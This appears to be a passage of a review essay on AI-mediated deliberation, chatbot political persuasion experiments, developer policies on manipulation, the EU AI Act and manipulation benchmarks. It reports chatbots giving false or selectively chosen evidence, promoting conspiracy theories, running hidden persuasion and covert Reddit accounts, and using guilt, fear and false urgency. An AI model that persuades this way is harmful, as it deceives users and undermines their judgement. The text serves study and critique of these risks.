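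The researchers repeated the procedure with 200 people chosen to represent the British population, who met online for an hour a week over three weeks. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent. Opinions on Brexit did not change. Unlike participants in a deliberative poll, these people heard from no experts and received no briefing, and the machine does not check facts. If all five members of a group believed a false rumour about asylum seekers, it could write a well-worded group statement that repeated the rumour.

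### Is endorsement the same as agreement?

The system's name invites a comparison with Habermas, and critics say the system compares badly. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the design puts too much weight on agreement, confines each participant to a private space, and breaks deliberation into separate tasks. People supply opinions and grade the results, and the machine carries out the steps in between.

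In *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, Volpe accepts that AI can help deliberation but questions what kind of agreement a consensus generator produces. As Zaghouani (2026) reports in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, Volpe points out that Habermas does not want discussion steered towards consensus as its goal.

The point about private participation is hard to answer. In Habermas's account, the shopkeeper's assent counts because she could have questioned a claim and made someone defend it. With the machine, she can criticise a statement, but she gets a new statement instead of an answer. She can't ask about the florist's opinion if it puzzles her, and the florist doesn't find out that her own remark about deliveries changed somebody's mind.

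The other worry is that the smaller model learns to predict what people will rank highly, whatever their reasons. A statement such as "The street should be safe for children and good for trade" might please all five members and settle nothing. This resembles Klenk's account of manipulators, who use whatever works without caring whether it helps people see their reasons. The comparison is only partial, since nobody hides the process from the participants and they can reject every draft. The outside judges also found the machine's statements more informative than the human ones, so the machine does not seem to win by being vague. But the human mediators were also paid for approval, and may have been vague for the same reason.

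Tessler and colleagues anticipated part of the criticism. They say that a statement need not express a single view, and that people may endorse it as a fair record of a "settled disagreement". On this reading, the statement is useful and avoids Mouffe's complaint about councils that announce a consensus when some residents still object. But they measured endorsement by asking participants whether they personally agreed with the statement, which fits this reading less well, because someone can think a record is fair without agreeing with it.

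In a later essay, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2025) consider how the system might help with a problem Fishkin had described, which is that it is difficult to involve large numbers of people, treat them equally and have them deliberate properly all at once. They think AI could help with all three, but that this will take more experiments, better technology and more theory. In the 2024 article they had already said that anyone using the machine for real decisions should make it part of a larger process with carefully chosen participants. A council could follow that advice by giving residents the machine's statement at the start of a meeting, where the shopkeeper could put her question to the florist.

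### Newer designs

Zaghouani proposes changing what the system tries to achieve. His version would still draft statements, but would choose among them by a score with four parts:

score = a × endorsement + b × coverage + c × diversity − d × erasure

Endorsement is the predicted approval. Coverage measures how well the statement reflects each cluster of opinion in the group. Diversity does the same for minority clusters, with extra weight for those that participants mark as important. Erasure measures how far the statement leaves out significant criticisms. The bland sentence about safety and trade would do well on endorsement but lose points on the other three, because it mentions neither the florist's deliveries nor the tenants' sleep.

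Zaghouani also wants each clause to carry a record of the contributions behind it. To check the record, the system would remove a contribution and write the clause again. If removing the florist's comment makes the clause about trolleys disappear, her comment probably produced it. Members could challenge a clause that misrepresents them, normally up to three times in a round, and no statement would be final until people had approved it.

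Zaghouani offers this as a plan for others to test, and parts of it may be difficult. The system would judge whether a statement covers an opinion by how similar the two texts are, so it could wrongly match "The closure would ruin the florist" with "The closure would not ruin the florist". Setting the four weights is also a political choice, because a high value for *d* protects dissenters and a high value for *a* favours whatever most people like. Zaghouani suggests that organisers and participants' representatives agree on limits for the weights beforehand. This is better than leaving the choice to the programmers, but a town divided over closing a street may find it just as hard to agree on the weights.

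Having language models conduct the whole discussion looks less promising. Zaghouani cites a 2025 test of procedures in which several models deliberated with one another. Picking the best of several separate answers worked about six times better than the best of these procedures.

Fishkin's group has automated a different part of the process, using software to moderate small groups on video calls in its online polls. This saves the cost of travel, hotels and human moderators. The software does not write the group's conclusions, so participants can still ask one another what they mean and hear the answers directly. In *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues use a larger experiment than usual to ask whether this kind of deliberation also makes people more thoughtful voters.

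## What conversation with AI does to beliefs

Software that moderates a discussion leaves the group to reach its own conclusions. In most experiments on AI and opinion, researchers instead pick a conclusion, tell a chatbot to argue for it and measure how much the other person's opinion changes. Opinions often change a lot, at least for a while. The size of the change doesn't show whether people agreed freely, so it matters how the chatbots changed their minds.

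### More facts, including false ones

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest of these experiments, which recruited 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated political statements from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with one of 19 language models for about nine minutes, and rated the statements again. The model had instructions to persuade them of a particular position. The researchers measured the effect by comparing the final ratings with those of a control group that had no such conversation.

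A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o changed people's views 41 per cent more than a 200-word message written by the same model.

In these experiments, giving the models personal information, such as someone's reasons for her view or her age and party, made them less than half a point more persuasive. Many people fear that AI will persuade by tailoring its arguments to each individual in this way, but other changes had larger effects. Most of those changes made the models less accurate.

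| Change | Extra persuasion, in points | Accuracy of the model's claims |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power for the model's basic training | 1.6 | Larger models were more accurate if their later training was the same |
| A newer version of GPT-4o in place of an older one | 3.5 | 13 points fewer claims were accurate |
| Software that picks the most persuasive reply (freely available models) | 2.3 | 2 points fewer claims were accurate |
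| An instruction to give facts and evidence | 2.3 | For the newer GPT-4o, 62 per cent of claims were accurate, against 78 per cent with other instructions |

The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size but differed in the later training that shapes how a model answers. The software that picked replies was trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's view. At each turn the chatbot wrote at least twelve replies, and the software sent the one it predicted would change the person's view most. Choosing replies this way comes close to manipulation as Klenk describes it.

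Information usually worked best in these experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues tried eight sets of instructions, including telling stories, appealing to the listener's own moral values, and "deep canvassing", in which a campaigner listens without judging. The instruction to give facts and evidence did best, while moral appeals and deep canvassing did worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 of a point more persuasion. Freeborn and colleagues had found that evidence did slightly worse than average in Reddit debates, but they could only observe what people chose to write. Hackenburg and colleagues' result is more convincing because they assigned the instructions at random.

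Fact-checking software rated 81 per cent of all the models' claims as accurate, but accuracy was lower where persuasion was strongest. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions had an effect of 15.9 points and that 30 per cent of its claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent on average.

Some evidence suggests that lies don't persuade better than facts. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it produced more false claims but was no more persuasive. It seems more likely that whatever makes a model produce many claims also makes those claims less accurate.

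### Voters, debaters and canvassers

In *Persuading Voters Using Human-Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025), David Rand, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues tested whether chatbots could persuade voters. In the American part, described in Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*, people explained their preferences in writing before the 2024 presidential election. They then spent about six minutes with a chatbot that had been given their explanation and argued for either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. Trump supporters moved almost four points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and Harris supporters moved more than two points towards Trump.

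Conversations with chatbots moved opposition supporters in Canada and Poland by up to ten points before those countries' 2025 elections, according to Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025). About one in ten people there changed how they said they would vote, compared with one in 25 in the United States. Rand warned that saying how one will vote is not the same as voting, and a month later only a third of the American effect remained. The chatbots relied mostly on politeness and evidence, and were far less persuasive when the researchers told them not to use facts. Most of their claims were accurate, but those arguing for right-leaning candidates made more false ones, which Rand attributes to the models' training material.

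These studies left open whether a skilled person could persuade as well as AI. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared several leading models with five groups of human persuaders. The models and humans held text conversations with 6,923 people in all, mostly about British policy, and the researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person. The debaters among the human persuaders had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics and could win up to £1,000.

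| Persuader | Preparation | Average effect, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice of the topics | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 |
| Leading debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 8 more hours, with a tool that showed what the AI would have written | 9.7 |
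| AI | Instructions to give information | About 13 |

The AI's lead seems to come from speed. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it only tied with the coached debaters. Across all the human and AI groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

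The researchers also tested whether AI could get people to act. People talked to either an AI or a canvasser from a firm that had previously raised money for Save the Children, and could then donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with people who had talked about something else, those who talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more and those who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more.

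The canvassers normally work face to face, and none of the persuaders could paste in prepared text. The results therefore show that AI persuades strangers better than experts do in typed conversation, which is how much campaigning now happens, but not that it would persuade someone better than a friend could in person.

### Arguing for conspiracy theories

Persuasive AI would do less harm if people were more easily moved towards the truth than away from it. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether they are in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and assigned each person to a chatbot that argued for or against the theory. Fact-checking software classed 91 per cent of the theories as false.

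In the first of four studies, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. Belief rose by 13.6 points when this version argued for a theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against one. The ordinary version had much the same effect in both directions. People who heard the case for a theory also rated the chatbot's arguments as stronger than people who heard the case against one did.

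One participant in a study began 49 per cent confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. After a chatbot supplied invented evidence, the participant's confidence rose to 99 per cent. It fell to 10 per cent after a second conversation, in which a chatbot corrected the false claims. Most people in the study ended up believing less than when they started. But they were corrected straight away, and the researchers knew exactly which claims were false, whereas someone misled by a chatbot at home may never be corrected.

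Costello and colleagues then told the ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It still lowered belief by 11 points when assigned to argue against a conspiracy theory, but now raised it by only 4.6 when assigned to promote one. In about 15 per cent of the latter conversations, it failed to promote the theory and often argued against it instead. Newer models, tested without the instruction to be truthful, varied in whether they promoted conspiracy theories when told to. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mostly argued against them, and belief fell by 14 points. Models from Anthropic, Google and xAI generally promoted them, and belief rose by between 16 and 23 points.

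Accuracy did not remove the problem entirely. The ordinary GPT-4o raised belief in the conspiracy by 11.5 points even in the quarter of conversations where its claims were most accurate. It could do this by picking suggestive facts and leaving out their context, which Costello and colleagues call "paltering".

When a chatbot is right, it also persuades mainly through evidence. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports experiments in which chatbots argued against conspiracy theories under different instructions. Chatbots told not to use facts or reasoned counterarguments lowered belief by only 3.8 points. Every other instruction lowered it much more, even the instruction to be brief, which halved the length of the conversations.

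Chatbots can affect opinions without arguing for anything. A study in *PNAS Nexus* found that seemingly neutral historical summaries moved readers' opinions. Ordinary chatbots may add a similar slant by remembering their users. In an audit just before the November 2026 American elections, 160 people put the same election questions to their own ChatGPT accounts with the memory switched on and off. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports that memory moved the answers towards the user's own party by roughly a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. The slant came from what the answers emphasised. When asked for voting advice, ChatGPT recommended a vote in only 2 of 576 answers. The figures are preliminary, and the audit did not measure the answers' effect on users.

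### Eight weeks against one conversation

In November 2026 the political scientist Joshua Kalla reported a field experiment with 3,160 people that makes the laboratory results look less alarming. Eight weeks of concealed persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation moved them by 0.36. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers are spread. If one standard deviation were 25 points on a 100-point scale, the eight weeks would have moved people by less than one point and the single conversation by nine points.

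The single conversation was therefore about as persuasive as those in other experiments, so Kalla's result is consistent with theirs. It suggests that influence is much weaker when people have not set out to discuss the subject. A chatbot that hides its aim has to fit its arguments into conversations about other things, so it probably makes fewer arguments, and the user may not be paying attention to politics. Either would weaken persuasion that depends on large amounts of information. The two conditions also differed in other ways, so concealment itself may not be the reason.

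Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, divide persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. Laboratory experiments mainly measure acceptance, because the researchers pay people to take part. Chatbots do well on that measure. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found in experiments with 19,145 people that seven leading models were more persuasive than ordinary campaign advertisements.

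Getting voters to receive the message is the harder step for campaigns. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that one Democratic firm sent over three million texts before the 2026 elections, which led to about 35,000 conversations between voters and its AI. If each text went to a different voter, and each conversation moved someone by 13 points, as in the contest with the debaters, the average change among everyone texted would be about 0.15 points.

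When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with 2,782 participants from their policy experiments five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect of the human persuaders. The effect that remained is some evidence that participants weren't only telling the researchers what they seemed to want to hear, since someone who was just being polite would have little reason to give the same answer months later.

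Laboratory results therefore overstate what a campaign could achieve by using chatbots to approach voters, though they are a fair guide to how talking to one affects people. They may matter more for chatbots that people choose to consult, because the company behind a popular one would already have an audience. In surveys cited by CITP Blog, between 8 and 40 per cent of American adults said they had used AI for election information, depending on the question. Kalla's result suggests that slipping persuasion into everyday chatbot use would move each person very little, but even a small shift could decide a close election if it reached most voters and favoured one side.

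### What the listener could know and check

Everyone in these experiments could reject what the chatbot told them, and many did. In the contest with the debaters, 48 per cent of those who began by opposing a policy supported it after talking to the AI, which is a high share but still less than half. Nobody threatened the participants or kept them from reading the other side afterwards. In that respect, those who agreed did so more freely than a shopkeeper whose council has banned the leaflets.

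Checking the claims was much harder, because 37 claims in a conversation of about 14 minutes is roughly one every 23 seconds. People could barely tell when claims were wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues found hardly any connection between how many of a persuader's claims were false and whether the listener felt it had made things up. Listeners' sense of having learned a lot was linked as closely to false claims as to true ones.

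A person who changes her mind because of false evidence may still reason well. Like the shopkeeper who believed an invented trade survey, she responds to what would be a good reason if it were true. Whether somebody lied to her or a model produced the error without anyone intending it matters for blame. But in both cases her agreement depends on a false claim, and she would have reason to withdraw it if she found out.

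True evidence can also mislead the shopkeeper if someone chose it to win the argument. Suppose thirty towns have closed their main streets to cars, and trade rose in ten of them and fell in the other twenty. A chatbot arguing for the closure describes only the ten. The shopkeeper checks every figure and finds them all correct. She still can't tell whether closures usually help or hurt trade, because a chatbot looking only for successes could have found ten in either case. As Rand says in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), arguments made of accurate claims "can still mislead by omission".

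Lawyers and campaigners select their evidence in the same way, and we don't usually say that this stops people from judging freely. At a town meeting, an opponent can describe the other twenty towns. A private conversation has no opponent, so the shopkeeper has to think to ask about the failures herself. She is more likely to ask if she knows the chatbot has instructions to support the closure.

The experiments differ in how much researchers told participants. Vanguard reports that the voters in the *Nature* study knew beforehand that they would be talking to AI. Hackenburg and Wagner's participants did not know whether their partner was human. Costello and colleagues told people afterwards if the chatbot had deceived them. Kalla deliberately concealed the persuasion, which lasted eight weeks.

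An honest persuader should be able to say what he is doing without ruining his case. *Just the Facts* in effect tested this with chatbots. When the researchers told people that the AI would try to persuade them, the AI still lowered belief in conspiracies by about nine points, and the researchers detected no loss of persuasive power. The comparison was too imprecise to rule out a loss of a few points, but most of the effect did not depend on hiding the AI's aim.

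Whether people know that a chatbot is trying to persuade them seems to matter more in politics than with conspiracy theories. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment with 1,500 British adults, found that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent made it less persuasive. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a warning before the conversation helped people resist persuasion. Perhaps people mind an announced aim less when they expect the facts to settle the question, as they may with a conspiracy theory, than when the question is partly about values.

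But resisting persuasion isn't always a sign of better judgement. According to *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), people are also less persuaded by a chatbot when they think it is politically biased. Someone who distrusts a chatbot may dismiss its accurate claims as well as its false ones. Disclosure helps most if it prompts people to ask what the chatbot has left out.

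### "I understand your perspective"

Chatbots also sound understanding, which may influence people separately from the evidence. In *I understand your perspective*, Dönmez and Falenska (2026) studied this using Habermas's theory of communicative action. They had three language models reply to posts from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, then compared these replies with human ones that had changed the poster's mind.

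Nearly all of the models' replies expressed trust in the poster, often in the words of the paper's title, while few of the successful human replies did. The models also tended to match the social tone of the post. In 83 per cent of cases, readers recruited online thought the model's reply was more likely than the human one to change the poster's mind. The readers were guessing, because the original posters never saw the models' replies. The models were already old, too. Still, the result fits the finding that people rated AI as more empathetic than the canvassers.

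Dönmez and Falenska treat expressions of trust and similarity as signs of communicative action. Habermas would need more than the right words, because the neighbour who talked about the children to get the loading bay used them too. He would ask whether the listener can question the chatbot's claims to truth, rightness and sincerity.

A chatbot arguing for the closure can meet part of this standard. The shopkeeper can check any sales figures it cites, whose accuracy doesn't depend on who passed them on, and she can weigh its argument that the closure is fair to traders. But when it says it understands her perspective, she cannot test its sincerity. She could test the neighbour's by watching where the neighbour parks, but a chatbot does nothing outside the conversation that could confirm or contradict what it says. If it has been instructed to change her mind, it would produce the same sympathetic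 phrase whatever her perspective was. She can reasonably be persuaded by its evidence once she has checked it, but its sympathy gives her no reason to agree.

### The Reddit experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView that debated people who took them for other users. The experiment became public in 2025, and the researchers stopped it after an ethical outcry. Reddit later authorised the forum's moderators to release an archive of the comments. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed that archive in *How Far Did They Go?*, looking among other things at how the accounts presented an identity, signalled authority and aligned themselves with the people they addressed.

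In the researchers' defense, the posters had asked strangers to change their minds, so nobody forced unwanted arguments on them. They could reply, and a sound argument is still sound if a machine wrote it. The experiment could also help show what happens when people argue about topics they chose themselves, which laboratory experiments leave uncertain.

But the posters had agreed to hear from other people. This matters most when a reply relies on who is speaking. Suppose the shopkeeper posts her objections to the closure and gets a reply, apparently from a florist whose own street closed last year and whose trade recovered within months. She can't check the florist's books. She believes the story because she thinks someone lived through it and has no reason to lie. If software wrote it, nobody gave that testimony, and the story can't show anyone what living through a closure is like, which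 was Young's reason for valuing stories. Once people know that such accounts exist, they also have reason to doubt the real florists.

Researchers usually defend concealment by saying that people behave differently if they know they are in an experiment. In this case that defence partly counts against the researchers. If the posters would have given the replies the same weight knowing that a machine wrote them, concealing this did little to change their minds, though the researchers still owed them the choice of whether to take part. If the posters would have given the replies less weight, some of those who changed their minds did so because the researchers hid this from them.

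## Rules and tests for AI systems that influence belief

Outside experiments, what a chatbot may do to people's political opinions depends on the law and on the company that built it. Some developers now publish rules on how their systems may change a person's mind, and the European Union has banned certain kinds of manipulation by AI. Researchers have also tried to measure whether a system persuades people acceptably. Developers, lawmakers and researchers all have to turn the idea of free assent into rules or tests that a programmer or a judge can apply, although philosophers still disagree about what manipulation is.

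### What developers ask of their own systems

*Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic wrote and uses in training, describes how the company wants its chatbot, Claude, to behave. Anthropic wants Claude to influence people only through legitimate means such as evidence, demonstrations and good arguments. Claude may appeal to emotion or self-interest if the appeal is accurate and relevant, but it may not offer bribes or exploit psychological weaknesses. This rule is similar to Noggle's distinction between fair and manipulative appeals to emotion.

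Anthropic forbids Claude to lie or to give people a false impression through true statements or selective emphasis. For example, if thirty towns closed their main streets to cars, and trade rose in ten and fell in twenty, Claude should not tell a shopkeeper about only the ten.

Anthropic offers a rule of thumb for harder cases. If Claude would not be comfortable telling someone how it is influencing them, or expects that they would be upset to find out, that is a "red flag for manipulation". This resembles the idea that honest persuaders can state their aim without ruining their case. The rule works well for hidden motives and invented facts, but less well for open pressure such as nagging, which conceals nothing.

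On political questions, Anthropic wants people of all parties to see Claude as fair. By default, Claude should give balanced information, prefer neutral words to loaded ones, and make the best case for most viewpoints when asked. It should generally keep its political opinions to itself unless asked, as most professionals do with the public. But it should not give deliberately noncommittal answers, which Anthropic regards as dishonest.

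Businesses that build products on Claude can change some of these defaults. A debating app, for example, can have Claude argue for one side only. Anthropic sees nothing dishonest in this, or in writing a persuasive essay on request, because the user knows that Claude is not giving its own view. Businesses may not have Claude deceive users in ways that could harm them, or have it claim to be human when someone sincerely asks whether it is.

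Claude's role is less clear when a council puts it on the town website with instructions to promote the street closure. Anthropic says Claude should generally let a business change Claude's political defaults, but only within Anthropic's other rules, one of which forbids misleading people by selective emphasis. The case resembles the debating app if the council tells residents about the instructions. Otherwise, the shopkeeper may think Claude is giving impartial advice when it is arguing for the closure.

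OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes its rules as the Model Spec. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, by the blogger thezvi, discusses the first version, from May 2024, whose defaults included "Don't try to change anyone's mind". That rule would keep a chatbot from campaigning, but taken literally it would also stop the chatbot from correcting a shopkeeper who had misread the council's proposal.

In February 2025 OpenAI revised its Model Spec. A principle titled "Seek the truth together" now asked models to help users make their own decisions. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* explains that this includes not steering users with an agenda. The new version also described refusing to discuss a topic as "itself a form of agenda", a line quoted in Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by thezvi, lists among the new version's rules one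 against helping anyone with the targeted manipulation of political views. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) treats targeted or large-scale manipulation as a red line, along with undermining people's autonomy.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains which rules people can override. No one can override the hard rules, which mostly concern serious or illegal harm. Objectivity is a default that a user or developer can change, but only with an explicit instruction, so that the model doesn't drift towards a user's politics because of how she phrases her questions. OpenAI also promises never to use its own background instructions in ChatGPT to make answers less objective on purpose. It makes no such promise for products that other companies build, where the developer can change the default with an instruction the user may never see.

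Anthropic and OpenAI disagree about how much to leave to a model's judgement. Anthropic mostly prefers good judgement to strict rules, while OpenAI does not want a model to decide which instructions are good for society. Both companies admit that their models sometimes depart from their published guidelines.

Neither document settles what happens when honesty would harm the company's interests. University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* includes the criticism that Claude's loyalty to Anthropic could affect what it tells researchers investigating the company or users comparing it with a competitor. Anthropic does write that Claude should not favour the company's interests when deciding how to help people. An outsider would still want to test whether Claude follows this rule, since Anthropic writes the rule, trains the system and reports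 on the result.

### The European ban

A company can rewrite its own rules whenever it likes. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, binds companies whether they agree with it or not, and Article 5 prohibits some manipulative uses of AI altogether. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, quote the 2023 draft of the ban. Under that wording, a system has to meet four conditions before the ban applies:

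- It uses "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
- Its aim or its effect is to distort materially what a person or group does.
- It does this by "appreciably impairing the person's ability to make an informed decision", and she decides something she would not otherwise have decided.
- The decision causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm to her or to other people.

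The Act as passed also requires significant harm, as Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, point out.

Suppose the council's chatbot tells the shopkeeper at the start that it supports the closure. It gives her the sales figures from all thirty towns, argues that the ten towns where a closure succeeded resemble her own, and links to the traders' leaflet against the closure. She changes her vote. The chatbot has affected what she does, but it did so by informing her, so it does not meet the first condition or the third. It is lawful under this wording even if the closure later ruins her.

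A lender's chatbot is a more doubtful case. After the street closes, the shopkeeper's takings fall and she asks the chatbot about a loan. The lender uses software that tests different wordings and keeps whichever gets the most people to sign. The chatbot tells her, falsely, that the interest rate is available only until midnight. She signs that evening, with her flat as security, without asking her bank for a quote.

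A false deadline is deceptive, but the lender could deny that it was "purposefully" deceptive, because no employee thought of it. A court might reply that the lender purposely rewarded signatures and took no care over how the chatbot got them. The second condition is easier to meet because it covers effects as well as aims. For the third condition, the deadline kept her from comparing offers, though the lender will say that she would have borrowed anyway. For the fourth, losing her flat would surely be significant harm, but paying slightly more interest than the bank would have charged probably would not.

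The ban differs most from the ideal of free assent in requiring harm. If the council's chatbot had invented its sales figures, the shopkeeper would have had as little chance to judge the closure as she had to judge the loan. But it would be hard to show that one changed vote about a street caused anyone significant harm, and the closure might turn out well for her.

This may still be a sensible limit for a law. Without it, officials would have to decide which political arguments had impaired voters' judgement, and they would be tempted to find manipulation mainly in their opponents' arguments. A company can hold its own chatbot to a higher standard without giving anyone that power.

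### Looking for the mechanism

El-Sayed and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google DeepMind, argue that efforts to prevent harm from persuasive AI have paid too much attention to outcomes and too little to how a system persuades. Rational persuasion can lead to harm, as when someone convinces a babysitter with good reasons to give a child a nutritious meal and neither of them knows that the child is allergic to it. A system can also benefit someone by deceiving them, for example by inventing a diagnosis that frightens a smoker into quitting.

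They use "persuasion" as a broad term that includes manipulation. On their definition, a system's output is manipulative if it meets three conditions:

1. It is likely to shape, reinforce or change someone's behaviour, beliefs or preferences.
2. It does so by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information.
3. It is likely to undermine the autonomy, quality or integrity of her decision-making.

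The definition does not depend on what the system intends, which avoids an argument about whether a chatbot can intend anything. It also lets developers act before anyone is harmed. If guilt and false urgency are mechanisms of manipulation, software can search conversations for them. El-Sayed and colleagues suggest instructing models not to manipulate, training other software to flag manipulative text, and having testers try to provoke it.

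They think chatbots need such checks more than older media did. A chatbot can adjust its approach after every reply, and nobody but the user reads most of these conversations. Over time, it can also shift someone's beliefs in steps too small to notice.

El-Sayed and colleagues admit that the line between manipulation and rational persuasion is "hard to sustain in practice". Their example is a fitness coach who cites sound evidence about health while making his client ashamed of her body. The third condition is also hard to apply. The surgeon who tells a patient that 90 per cent survive an operation uses a known bias. Whether he has made her decision worse depends on whether she was already too frightened or not frightened enough. Software can find his sentence in the transcript, but it may be unable to determine how frightened she was.

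### Google DeepMind's test of Gemini

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied this approach to the company's own model, Gemini 3 Pro, in a study with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, a choice between two investment funds, or a choice between two food supplements. The funds and supplements were fictitious, and each pair had a cautious option and one with bigger benefits and risks.

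After recording an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, each participant entered one of three conditions:

- A chatbot with a hidden goal, such as winning support for the policy, and instructions to use manipulative tactics.
- A chatbot with the same kind of goal but no instruction to manipulate. The researchers told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation.
- A set of cards, with no chatbot, whose arguments favoured one option.

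Participants then gave their opinion again and had the chance to act on it. They could sign a petition or ask to see an adviser, and they could give up part of a bonus to support a campaign, invest in the fund or try the supplement. They believed these offers were real. At the end, the researchers told them the truth and checked that they had understood it.

To measure manipulation as a process, the researchers had a language model search the policy conversations for eight tactics: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning other groups, making someone doubt her surroundings, making her doubt her own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3 per cent of replies from the chatbot instructed to manipulate and in 8.8 per cent of replies from the chatbot given only a goal.

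The second figure is relevant to whether a system can manipulate people without anyone intending it to. The researchers told that chatbot to argue for a given conclusion and not to deceive, but it still sometimes used guilt or fear. Klenk describes manipulators as people who do not care how they persuade, which fits this behavior better than accounts that require a plan to trick someone.

The chatbots usually changed more minds than the cards did, but instructions to manipulate made less difference than one might expect.

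| Subject | Chatbots compared with cards | Effect of instructions to manipulate |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both reversed or strengthened more opinions and won more signatures, with no clear effect on donations | None detected |
| Investment | Both reversed or strengthened more choices and got more people to stake their bonus | Strengthened more existing choices |
| Food supplements | The one with only a goal strengthened fewer preferences than the cards did | Reversed more preferences |

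People were less likely to move toward the chatbot's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in conversations where it sowed doubt about their surroundings or maligned other people. These are only correlations, and a chatbot may appeal to guilt when someone is already resisting it. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that developers should measure how often a system tries to manipulate people separately from how often it succeeds. They also found that results from one subject or country did not predict those from another. Indian participants in particular differed from British and American ones on most measures.

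The measure of success counts everyone who changed their mind, including those who heard a good argument, so it cannot show that manipulation worked. The researchers acknowledge this by calling the measure "persuasive efficacy". The cards are also a difficult comparison. In the supplement study they took the form of reviews from a focus group and were unusually convincing, which may be why the chatbots did poorly there.

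More seriously, the list of tactics omits selective evidence, so a chatbot could get a perfect score even if it told the shopkeeper about only the ten successful towns. Invented statistics would count only if they took the form of a false promise or something similar. Independent experts helped to choose the eight tactics as the greatest threats to people's ability to deliberate, but in the large persuasion experiments, chatbots relied mainly on factual claims.

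### Deliberative polls as a yardstick

An alternative is to compare a chatbot's effects on people's views with those of a method most people already accept as fair. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses the deliberative poll, in which people hear both sides and talk to opponents. People who disagree about nuclear power, and so about whether a chatbot should make users like it more, may still agree that this is a good way to decide.

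The comparison worked like this:

1. The researchers took 65 proposals on 12 topics from four American deliberative polls, which Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab had run between 2019 and 2023. The polls had between 393 and 962 participants. About half the proposals concerned how chatbots should behave, and the rest dealt with energy, voting, taxes and benefits.
2. They recruited 4,088 Americans online and assigned each one at random to a topic and to one of six models, from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and DeepSeek.
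3. Participants rated the proposals on their topic from 0 to 10. Three-quarters of them then discussed the topic with the chatbot, which had no instructions to persuade them. The others talked to it about travel.
4. Everyone rated the proposals again, and the researchers compared the average change on each proposal with the change in the original poll.

One of the proposals was to give every newborn a savings bond. Support for this idea fell in both parties during the 2019 poll America in One Room. If support also fell among people who discussed it with a chatbot, the chatbot and the poll would have moved opinion on that proposal in the same direction.

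The conversations lasted about ten minutes, and 44 per cent of participants said that theirs had changed their views. Individual answers moved by an average of 0.94 points on the political proposals and 1.30 on those about chatbots. Proposals that had gained support in the polls also tended to gain it after the conversations, and the pattern was too strong to attribute to chance. Hewitt and colleagues found no such pattern among people who had talked about travel, so discussing the relevant topic seems to have caused it.

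However, the chatbots did not bring the parties together. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican had shrunk by 0.31 points in the polls, but it grew by a statistically insignificant 0.03 points after the chatbot conversations. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

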